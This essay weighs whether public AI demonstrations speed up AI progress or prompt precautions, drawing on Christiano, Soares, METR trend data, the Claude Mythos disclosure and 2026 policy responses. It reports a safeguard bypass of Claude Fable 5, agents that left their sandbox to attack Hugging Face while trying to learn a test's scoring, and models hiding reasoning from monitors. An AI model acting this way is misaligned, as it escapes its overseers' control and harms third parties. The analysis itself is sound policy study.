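Rohin Shah measures an advance by how long the rest of the field would have needed to make it. Here that time is zero, because a competitor had already made the advance, but an outsider couldn't have known that on 26 October. Judging demonstrations by public dates is generally a problem because companies keep much of their work private. An announcement that seems to put one company far ahead may only show that it published first.

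Earlier publicity may still have influenced Anthropic. Samoilova (2026), in the Russian-language *Models from OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, mentions that an internal OpenAI model had previously solved 372 mathematical problems. That news was public by 7 October, nine days before Claude found its algorithm. It may have encouraged Anthropic to try its own model on famous problems, though Anthropic may already have been doing so for months. There is no public evidence either way.

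Publication did help mathematicians. Both companies released full proofs that a computer could check, and a simpler refutation followed within about a month. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), a post on Cook's mathematics blog, describes it. Other people can simplify a proof only after they have seen it or found one for themselves.

Faster progress in mathematics needn't mean faster progress in AI, though. OpenAI's algorithm has two versions, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better one just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm won't help any AI company train its models faster. The news for rivals and investors was that an unreleased model could do mathematics of this kind.

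The two companies also learned how close they were to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the least caution in this situation, though for Emery-Xu and colleagues the answer would depend first on how decisive the race is. Neither company could have kept its work secret and still claimed the discovery, so researchers have a strong reason to publish even when a competitor learns something useful from it.

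### Warnings that recruit builders

People who warn that AI is dangerous may also bring in money and talent. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum post, argues that warnings of catastrophe help speed up AI progress, and that faster progress spreads the warnings. The title refers to a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and mice.

Only three of the post's seven pieces of evidence concern recruitment. One is Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Another is that talented engineers who hear the warnings might find the problem irresistible, or decide that somebody will build AGI anyway. The third is that funders and executives might hear of a technology powerful enough to end the world and see a business opportunity. The rest is mostly about how progress in AI helps the warnings spread. For example, Yudkowsky had been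 writing for many years, but *Time* published him only after AI had become much more capable.

The points about engineers and funders describe what people might do, with no example of anyone doing it. Altman's remark is about real events, but he runs an AI company and disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether to build AGI. He may have meant it sincerely, as a joke at Yudkowsky's expense, or both.

A commenter gave better evidence in the case of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg used to comment on a blog where Yudkowsky wrote, and the institute now called MIRI gave him a prize for his work. In 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference connected with the institute, where he and his future co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Connections in a community worried about AI thus led to money for building it. But the commenter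 noted that Legg had belonged to the same circle from the start and had helped to popularise the term AGI, so the warnings may have played no part in drawing him to AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger examples, because the founders of both said they were worried about the dangers of AI. One commenter thought OpenAI had sped up progress, while another wasn't sure its work had been pivotal. If Google would have built similar systems a year or two later, the warnings that led to OpenAI used up about that much time, far more than any post or video about an existing model plausibly could.

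Several commenters thought the effect had since faded, because people now build AI for profit, power and status and don't need to be told that it matters. That is consistent with the field's growth, since persuading one rich investor in 2010, when the field was smaller, could change which organisations existed. Warnings can still do harm if governments take them as reasons to race, as Karnofsky feared.

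Another commenter asked what anybody was supposed to do if telling people that AI could kill them made them want to build it. The commenter argued that saying nothing would only slow the builders a little, and nobody would be looking for the danger. Pretending that AI was useless hype might discourage investors, but the commenter thought people would see through the lie immediately.

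## Whether faster progress now leaves less time for safety work

A demonstration that brings money or a rival into AI speeds up progress for a while. Progress may then slow because the easy gains are gone and chips, money and trained people run short. That slowdown would restore some of the time lost for safety work.

Suppose a dangerous system needs a new training method, which researchers will finish in 2029, and a chip factory, which will open in 2030. An investor sees a striking video of what AI can do and pays for more researchers, who finish the method in 2028. The system still arrives in 2030, so safety researchers have lost no time. But if the factory were due to open in 2027, the system would arrive in 2028 instead of 2029, and safety researchers would lose a year.

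In practice, progress depends on many things at once, so the answer usually lies between these extremes. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced might bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Excitement about AI speeds up hardware improvements, the training of newcomers and product development by less than a year, because they proceed partly at their own pace.

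### The value of a later day

Christiano made a similar guess about AI agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. If someone sped up AI progress by one day in 2023 by improving agents, he expected later progress to slow by about half a day, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, and often much more.

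Let *r* be the share of the time that comes back, and *w* the value of a later day compared with a present one. A one-day speed-up costs one present day and returns *r* later days, each worth *w*. The net effect, measured in present days, is

*rw* − 1,

so the trade breaks even when *rw* = 1. If *w* is 2, the results are:

| Share returned (*r*) | Calendar time lost | Net value, in present days |
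|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 days | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 days | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 days | +0.8 |

Dangerous systems arrive sooner in every row. The last row is positive only because safety researchers lose a day of work on weak systems but gain most of a day on strong ones, which counts for more.

Christiano valued later days more highly because he expected researchers to study failures in the laboratory, using systems much closer to the ones that worry them. He also thought that an extra day for AI policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. After two more doublings, *w* would be 4, and the trade would break even if only a quarter of the lost time was recovered. He thought it implausible that the best policy research comes from altruists who would do it however distant the danger, because both the amount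 and the quality of policy research had risen as AI improved.

His reasoning can favour speeding up AI early. He thought the world would probably be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger research community and a great many worse computers. Further progress would then have required enormous spending or a lot of labour, making it easier for governments to regulate. But by 2023 he thought speeding up AI did harm on balance, because society was now working much harder to understand and adapt to the systems it had. He dated the change to around the release of GPT-3. Conjecture's staff agreed that there was a change but dated it to around GPT-2, so the two sides disagreed less on this than their essays suggest.

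### Which kinds of progress give time back

Christiano's figure of 0.5 applies to agents, which he thought had received too little investment. In a footnote, he adds that *r* must average zero over all kinds of progress. If everything in AI speeds up by one day, dangerous systems arrive one day sooner and none of that time is regained later. So if some kinds of progress give back time, others must have an *r* below zero.

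Christiano's main example of progress with a negative *r* is chips. A new chip factory doesn't improve this year's AI but greatly improves AI several years later, so funding one shortens timelines by more than its immediate effect suggests. He thought *r* was probably above zero for nearly all software progress and for investment specific to machine learning, but was well below zero for more and better computing power.

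This weakens the argument as a defence of publicity, because someone who posts a video can't choose what its viewers fund. Suppose 30% of the resulting progress comes from better agents, with an *r* of 0.5, and 70% comes from computing power, with an *r* of −0.3. The weighted average is −0.06, so none of the lost time comes back. The figure for computing power is only an illustration, but a large share of AI spending goes on chips and data centres.

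How much of the lost time is regained through slower progress later also depends on how quickly chipmakers respond to demand. Christiano expected that if AI companies bought every available chip in 2023, they could train bigger models the next year. Further growth would then have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and then for new factories, so each step would be slower than the last. The forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* instead assumes that AI companies' demand strongly affects the supply of what they need. One reader replied that chipmakers had first developed this hardware for video games, that it has other uses, and that people would go on running existing models even if companies stopped training new ones. Another commenter later cited efforts to build and restart nuclear power plants for data centres as evidence that supply does follow demand. If it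 does, early excitement about AI also leads chipmakers to build factories sooner, and less of the lost time is regained.

Conjecture's staff doubted that closing an overhang differs from discovering something new, and a commenter on their essay described when closing one would clearly do no harm. Somebody would have to be almost certain to close it eventually, and closing it early would have to leave later progress unchanged, so the impressive results could not lead anyone to invest more, and nobody could learn anything useful from having the better systems for longer. The commenter imagined a button that completes half of the remaining research at once, then halts research for as long as that half would have taken. Pressing it would not reduce the time available. Rohin Shah replied that closing an overhang can have a benefit even when it also has a downside. The commenter accepted this and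 claimed only that the downside is usually larger. A public demonstration is especially unlikely to meet the commenter's conditions, since people make one in order to be noticed.

If extra progress now means slower progress later, a pause should lead to a burst of catching up. *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that paused and later resumed larger training runs would continue at its old rate or return to where it would have been. It answers that the result would be somewhere in between, but doesn't estimate where. AI Impacts looked for such bursts in other fields in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found none. A later comment on the forum copy of that essay offered a possible exception. Figures for the tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011 seemed to show the US navy catching up between the world wars, and perhaps Italy's, but not those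 of the other great powers. The scarcity of examples suggests that *r* is often low, but the comparison with AI is loose because chips could keep getting better and cheaper during a pause.

### Safety research that has to happen in order

A later day is worth more than a present one only if safety researchers can do more with it. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, gives an example in which they can't. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into parallel five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

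If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. If somebody's work brings it two years closer, they will be a year short, even if that work also completes all 900 years of the divisible work. This is why Soares rejects the common defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities.

In this example *w* is 1, because the third year and the twenty-third each move the slow research forward by one year. An early speed-up therefore always loses research time unless all of it comes back later. Recovering part of it still matters, because a two-year speed-up that later gives back one year leaves 25 years, which is just enough.

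Soares thinks theoretical work and finding the right concepts are mostly serial, while many people can observe the behaviour of current systems at the same time. In the worst case, a field may need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to see the problem differently, a pattern he sees in the history of quantum physics. He calls his example a toy and says his real view is more complicated, but he expects serial time to be a key resource.

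A researcher replying to Bensinger and Soares thought that very little current alignment work was serial. Much of the theory seemed confused to this researcher, who thought it needed data from real systems that plan and understand their situation. Without such systems, researchers would struggle to tell real progress from a convincing mistake. Another commenter answered that this criticised existing work but did little to show what work was needed. Both agreed that an early paper on how a trained system might develop aims of its own was good conceptual research that hadn't required stronger AI.

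A comment on *A note about differential technological development* gives a more concrete example. Researchers can't make much sense of the visual patterns that a small network learns from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those in a much larger network trained on photographs. Better systems can therefore help even with serial research, by giving researchers something clearer to study. The commenter thought the useful question was which level of AI ability teaches researchers the most for the time it uses up.

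Another reader asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, a safety researcher who helps only with the divisible part of capability research has little effect on when AGI arrives. The reader suspected that Soares thinks little serial work remains in capability research, and the success of simply making models larger somewhat supports that view.

Later findings support the people who wanted better systems to study. Researchers could hardly have discovered that models hide their reasoning from monitors before models reasoned at length, so for work of that kind *w* is clearly above 1. But Soares's worry is about a theory that nobody has yet, and better experiments may not help anyone develop it sooner.

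### What people would do with the time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, asked in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development what the extra time would be for. If human researchers have to solve a hard version of the alignment problem, it could take them a very long time, because they are few and work slowly. AI systems could do the research much faster, but they would still need enough time and a great deal of computing power, and any agreement to slow AI down would have to let researchers use fairly advanced models.

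Yudkowsky and Soares favour a third plan, in which scientists first enhance human intelligence and the smarter people then work on alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since scientists must develop the methods, use them, and wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer might produce faster researchers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain copying.

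These plans imply different values of *w*. Someone who expects AI systems to do the alignment research should value a day near the end very highly, because that is when AI systems capable of doing it will exist. Someone who relies on enhanced humans needs an early start, because six months returned just before AGI arrives are worth almost nothing to a programme that still has ten years to run.

Carlsmith expects the first few years of a delay to help most, because researchers will do the easiest alignment work first. A delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year, so a year's delay that cut the risk from AI by one percentage point would remove about ten times as much risk as it added. He thinks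 a reduction of that size each year is quite achievable for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

### What has happened since 2023

If Christiano was right about chips and money, the rush of investment after ChatGPT should have made later growth harder. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $150 billion on capital projects in 2023. They plan to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much. Money and chips have grown scarcer in places, but spending has not levelled off.

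Progress in AI abilities hasn't slowed down either. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, roughly tripling each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with longer tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. A November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that models were still quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

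Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already predicted a slowdown. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently increased their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly, and couldn't keep increasing it that fast once it made up a large share of their computing budgets. This is the same kind of argument as Christiano's. METR's November update doesn't show whether the prediction was right, because growth can slow down and still be exponential, and the prediction also covers 2027.

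METR's estimates of the pace of AI progress seem fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. The true doubling time could still be different if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

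Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found faster progress, on three of the four measures it examined. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. For the three measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. These measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

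Reasoning models are a useful test of the effects of closing an overhang. Part of their improvement came from training that drew more out of existing models. On Christiano's account, using up those gains should have made the next ones harder to find, but progress sped up. This fits Conjecture's warning that one advance may reveal others.

So the slowdown has not appeared. Some time may still have come back, because *r* compares progress with what would have happened otherwise, and AI might have improved even faster in 2026 if companies had started the same work later. But the visible trend doesn't support a high value of *r*.

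Money must eventually become a limit. If the four companies' spending kept growing at its average rate since 2023, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current US GDP. But recovered time helps safety researchers only if it comes before dangerous systems do, so a shortage of money in 2030 would not help if those systems arrived in 2028.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, which could remove some of the limits Christiano was counting on. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively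 attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration in AI progress, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Earlier in 2026, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in computing power might explain one of Anthropic's strongest new models. If that alone had explained the acceleration, progress would soon have slowed again.

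The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Lorica, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't fully check an important finding about timelines.

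Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because the pace of progress doubled when research labour increased sharply, even though the growth of computing power had not sped up. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover them. Even if AI progress never becomes a runaway feedback loop, he expects fully automated research to make it two to three times faster.

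Some of the remaining delays come from steps that must be done in order. Epoch AI gives the example of redesigning a robot factory, where engineers must build and test one round of improvements before planning the next. Adding more AI researchers doesn't remove those steps, though better simulations or better coordination between agents might. Any recovered time would have to come from these delays.

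In 2023, Christiano considered automated research and concluded that it didn't change the result of the calculation. Suppose AI doubles the speed of all research in the later period. A later day then contains twice as much safety work, so *w* rises from 2 to 4. But an obstacle that would have delayed capability research for half a day now delays it for only a quarter of a day, so *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the product of *w* and *r* is still 1.

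The two effects cancel only if AI speeds up safety work as much as capability research. If it doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety work only 1.5 times as fast, *w* is 3, the product is 0.75, and each day of early speed-up loses a quarter of a day's value. If safety work doesn't speed up at all, the loss is half a day. But AI can't yet double the speed of building chip factories, so *r* may fall by less than half, which would make these losses smaller.

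There are signs that safety work is getting less help from AI. According to Newsroom America, METR also tested models' judgement in its November update by having them design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Designing evaluations and judging arguments that no computer can check are both important parts of safety work. Legislatures and courts have sped up even less than safety work has.

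The calculation has also changed since Christiano wrote in 2023, when the more valuable later days were still some years off. If AI is already helping to build its successors, those days may have arrived, and a day next year may be worth little more than a day today. With an *r* of 0.2 and a *w* of 1.2, for example, a one-day speed-up loses about three-quarters of a day's value, whereas it broke even with Christiano's figures for agents in 2023. A single post still uses up only minutes, but less of that time is likely to be regained later.

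## Whether demonstrations lead people to take precautions

A demonstration that leaves less time for safety work can still be worth making if it persuades somebody to take precautions. For example, a minister might fund a testing office, or a software company might fix its products before attackers learn how to break them. They have to notice the demonstration, learn the right lesson from it and be able to act.

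### People who explain a demonstration away

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks many viewers will learn nothing from demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration shows that an AI system lied to reach its goal. A sceptic who understands such systems can study the code and the training data, and reply that of course it lied under those conditions. An algorithm only follows its instructions, so its behaviour will never surprise someone who reasons about it well enough. People who couldn't have predicted the lie may also feel afterwards that it was obvious. Either way, the viewer sees no new reason to worry.

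Byrnes answers that people dismiss the danger for different reasons. The sceptic may be right about the algorithm but wrong about people, for example by assuming that no company would release a system known to lie. A demonstration of what the system does can't correct that mistake. Byrnes would tell the sceptic that the demonstration was for people who had expected the system to behave better, and would then argue about companies and governments.

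One of Byrnes's readers thought demonstrations fail only when they are weak. The reader imagined going back in time with a handgun to meet someone who understands the chemistry but laughs at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt anybody from a distance, and ending the argument by shooting an apple out of the person's hand. Byrnes agreed that a demonstration would change some people's minds, but he thought only real deaths could refute someone who believes nobody would switch on a murderous AI. The reader accepted that demonstrations won't persuade some people, and suggested asking what share of important officials one would persuade and how much it would cost.

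Another reader pointed out that sceptics also doubt different things. A person who thinks human-level AI is centuries away may reconsider after using ChatGPT. Someone who expects a very intelligent system to become kind needs to see one misbehave, preferably without being told to. Nobody can safely stage the relevant demonstration for a person who thinks AI could never escape human control.

A user of the same forum proposed aiming demonstrations at particular world leaders. Under this proposal, a demonstration would clearly be able to threaten leaders of several countries at once, in a way that each of them feels personally. It would be closer to a very good prank than to an assault, so that nobody goes to jail. It would rely mostly on narrow abilities, with just enough general intelligence to show that the system can direct itself, because otherwise the leaders may see only a weapon that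 they want to control. The proposal gave no example of a demonstration that had worked this way, and one that frightens leaders but leads them to the wrong conclusion could do more harm than one that bores them.

The same problem arises with ordinary people. Another forum user had friends who tried an AI model a few times and then remembered the worst result for about a year. Giving them a good coding tool sometimes convinced them that AI was powerful. But the user thought many people who accept this never consider what follows from it, and some safety researchers had responded by helping to build AI.

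### What experiments and polls can tell

A randomised experiment could answer part of the question by showing one group a striking AI ability and another group something unrelated, then comparing what each group wants governments to do. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on officials, or one that followed members of the public to see whether they later acted differently.

In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate social harms or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But reading a headline is different from watching a system do something, and people who report concern in a survey may not take precautions.

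Officials are hard to study partly because there are so few of them. Researchers need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%. An experiment on all 535 members of the US Congress could reliably detect only a shift of about 12 percentage points or more. It would probably miss the effect of a demonstration that changed ten members' minds, even though ten votes could decide a close vote.

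In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls don't show what caused these concerns, because respondents had used chatbots, heard about lost jobs and read about AI break-ins in the same few months.

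People's reactions to AI seem to depend only partly on what they see of it. In a 32-country Ipsos survey from 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous, though news of the same models had reached all of these regions.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In one case from 2026, defenders, competitors and a government all reacted to a single company's demonstration. In late March, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open, including a draft post about a new model. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the leak forced Anthropic to confirm the model existed and announce it earlier than planned. On 7 April the company presented Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't release the model to the public.

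Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained the decision by reporting that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Digital Watch added that Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model for a way to break into a program and have a working one the next morning.

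Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and repair flaws first. It described some flaws that developers had already fixed and withheld the details of the rest.

The announcement still showed rivals that such a model was possible, and it gave them a useful hint about how to build one. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained the model specifically for security work, and that the ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A competitor already improving its models in those areas now knew that it needed no special method.

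On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large Wall Street banks to warn them. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. Christiano had expected governments to respond in this way when they learn of a dangerous ability.

Some of this may have happened without publicity, though. Anthropic had privately briefed US officials beforehand. *The Zero-Day Monster*, a newsletter article, reported that Bessent and Vice President J.D. Vance had held a call with the heads of five AI companies and two security firms in the week before the launch. The public announcement probably mattered more to the many organisations that nobody had briefed.

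The announcement of Mythos also seems to have influenced policy. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which AI developers can voluntarily show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Anthropic said at the end of June that it had been working with officials on this approach for ten weeks, which means the work began about two weeks after the announcement.

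Rival companies' reactions are harder to interpret. Google and Microsoft joined the project as partners. OpenAI didn't, and Digital Watch cited reports that it was about six months behind in this kind of ability. *The Zero-Day Monster* says that Mythos prompted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to start sharing intelligence about threats. This is unlikely, because by the paper's own dates Bloomberg had reported the arrangement the day before the launch. The arrangement was also meant to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones.

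Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that by late June OpenAI was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. It did so at the government's request, and Sam Altman said publicly that the process wasn't quite what OpenAI thought best. Most of the work on the model had probably begun before Anthropic's announcement, which came less than three months earlier. Mythos is therefore better evidence that companies changed how they release models than that they changed how fast they develop them.

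Even so, the warning itself encouraged competition between countries. Anthropic's announcement cited the new cyber abilities as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Karnofsky had feared that people who heard about the danger would conclude that their own side had to get there first, and the announcement already included that conclusion.

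### The export controls

Anthropic kept models of this kind from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave trusted partners a less restricted version of the same model, Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

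A different demonstration had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but others could test its claim about weaker models, since several of the models it named were publicly available.

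The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Sobhan reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had required Anthropic in return to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if it failed.

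Anthropic had spent two months telling officials and the public how dangerous its best model was, and it then lost the use of that model for more than two weeks over something that other companies' models could also do. Other AI companies might see this as a punishment for openness and say less about the dangers of their own models.

But disclosure was probably only part of the reason. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 also suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

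The controls may have created new competitors as well. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which governments try to stop from spreading but also want to have.

### The calls for slower progress

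Company employees made the next appeal, and AI's measured abilities may have influenced it more than any staged event did. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement asking for tools to slow automated AI development, eventually attracted 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Its main reason is that AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. It also says competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

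Some signatories explained why they signed. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had been "a shock" even after three years of testing AI capabilities, which counts against Christiano's assumption that people who work with AI models already know what the models can do. Dawn Song of Meta cited two tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge. Many employees may already have favoured slower progress without knowing how many colleagues agreed, and a long list of names lets them all find out at once.

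Two developments persuaded Amodei to go further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

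His plan has three parts. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the heads of rival companies backed his call within 24 hours.

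The US government was less willing. A few days before Amodei's essay, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He had warned the banks about Mythos in April, so he had responded to AI's growing abilities with both a precaution and an argument for racing. Warning banks does not set the United States back in a race with China, whereas slowing development might.

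Later that month the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also produced an accord that, according to Amodei, recommended measures similar to embedding evaluators in companies. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly AI could improve itself.

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the growth of capabilities, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If AI keeps improving at its recent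 pace, the rules would by then apply to systems far more capable than the ones that prompted them.

### Staged demonstrations and real incidents

The Hugging Face break-in was harder to dismiss than a staged demonstration. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Although OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, as a sceptic could point out, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had evidently failed to contain them. The incident was therefore also evidence against the belief that companies will keep such systems under control, which Byrnes thought an ordinary demonstration couldn't weaken.

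The break-in led to at least one direct precaution. Curi and colleagues reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development afterwards. Martin, a former US Treasury official, put the break-in first among three causes of the wider change in opinion. The others were Anthropic's report that users had tried to get help with research relevant to biological weapons, and the growing number of people who had used AI or heard scientists warn about it.

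The timing makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the break-in. In the ten days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and presented an AI proof of a famous mathematical problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Any of these events could have influenced the executives who called for restraint. The employees' statement doesn't mention the break-in.

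Incidents also depend on earlier demonstrations for much of their effect. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed Amodei because he could see how fast the agents were improving. Someone who thought AI had stopped getting better could have treated it as an embarrassing failure of one company's security.

An older episode had a similar effect on a few well-known sceptics. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay, discusses the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, said he had become more worried about their dangers, particularly because companies were rushing to deploy them. The podcast host Russ Roberts also seemed to change his mind, but he did so while interviewing a guest who explained the risks calmly, so he may have needed the explanation as much as the scare. These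 two cases are also weak evidence of how many people didn't change their minds.

### Whether danger talk is marketing

Some people see warnings from AI companies as advertising, because a model that could threaten banks and power stations can presumably also do a customer's office work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", because a company with a model ahead of its competitors' can gain attention while it prepares a commercial version.

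The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes two other versions of the suspicion. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. The other, which he considers the most popular, is that companies want rules that only large firms with political connections can satisfy. He thinks all three versions are clearly false.

He first points out that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to a company, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people about AI, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are also evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts people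 from other harms.

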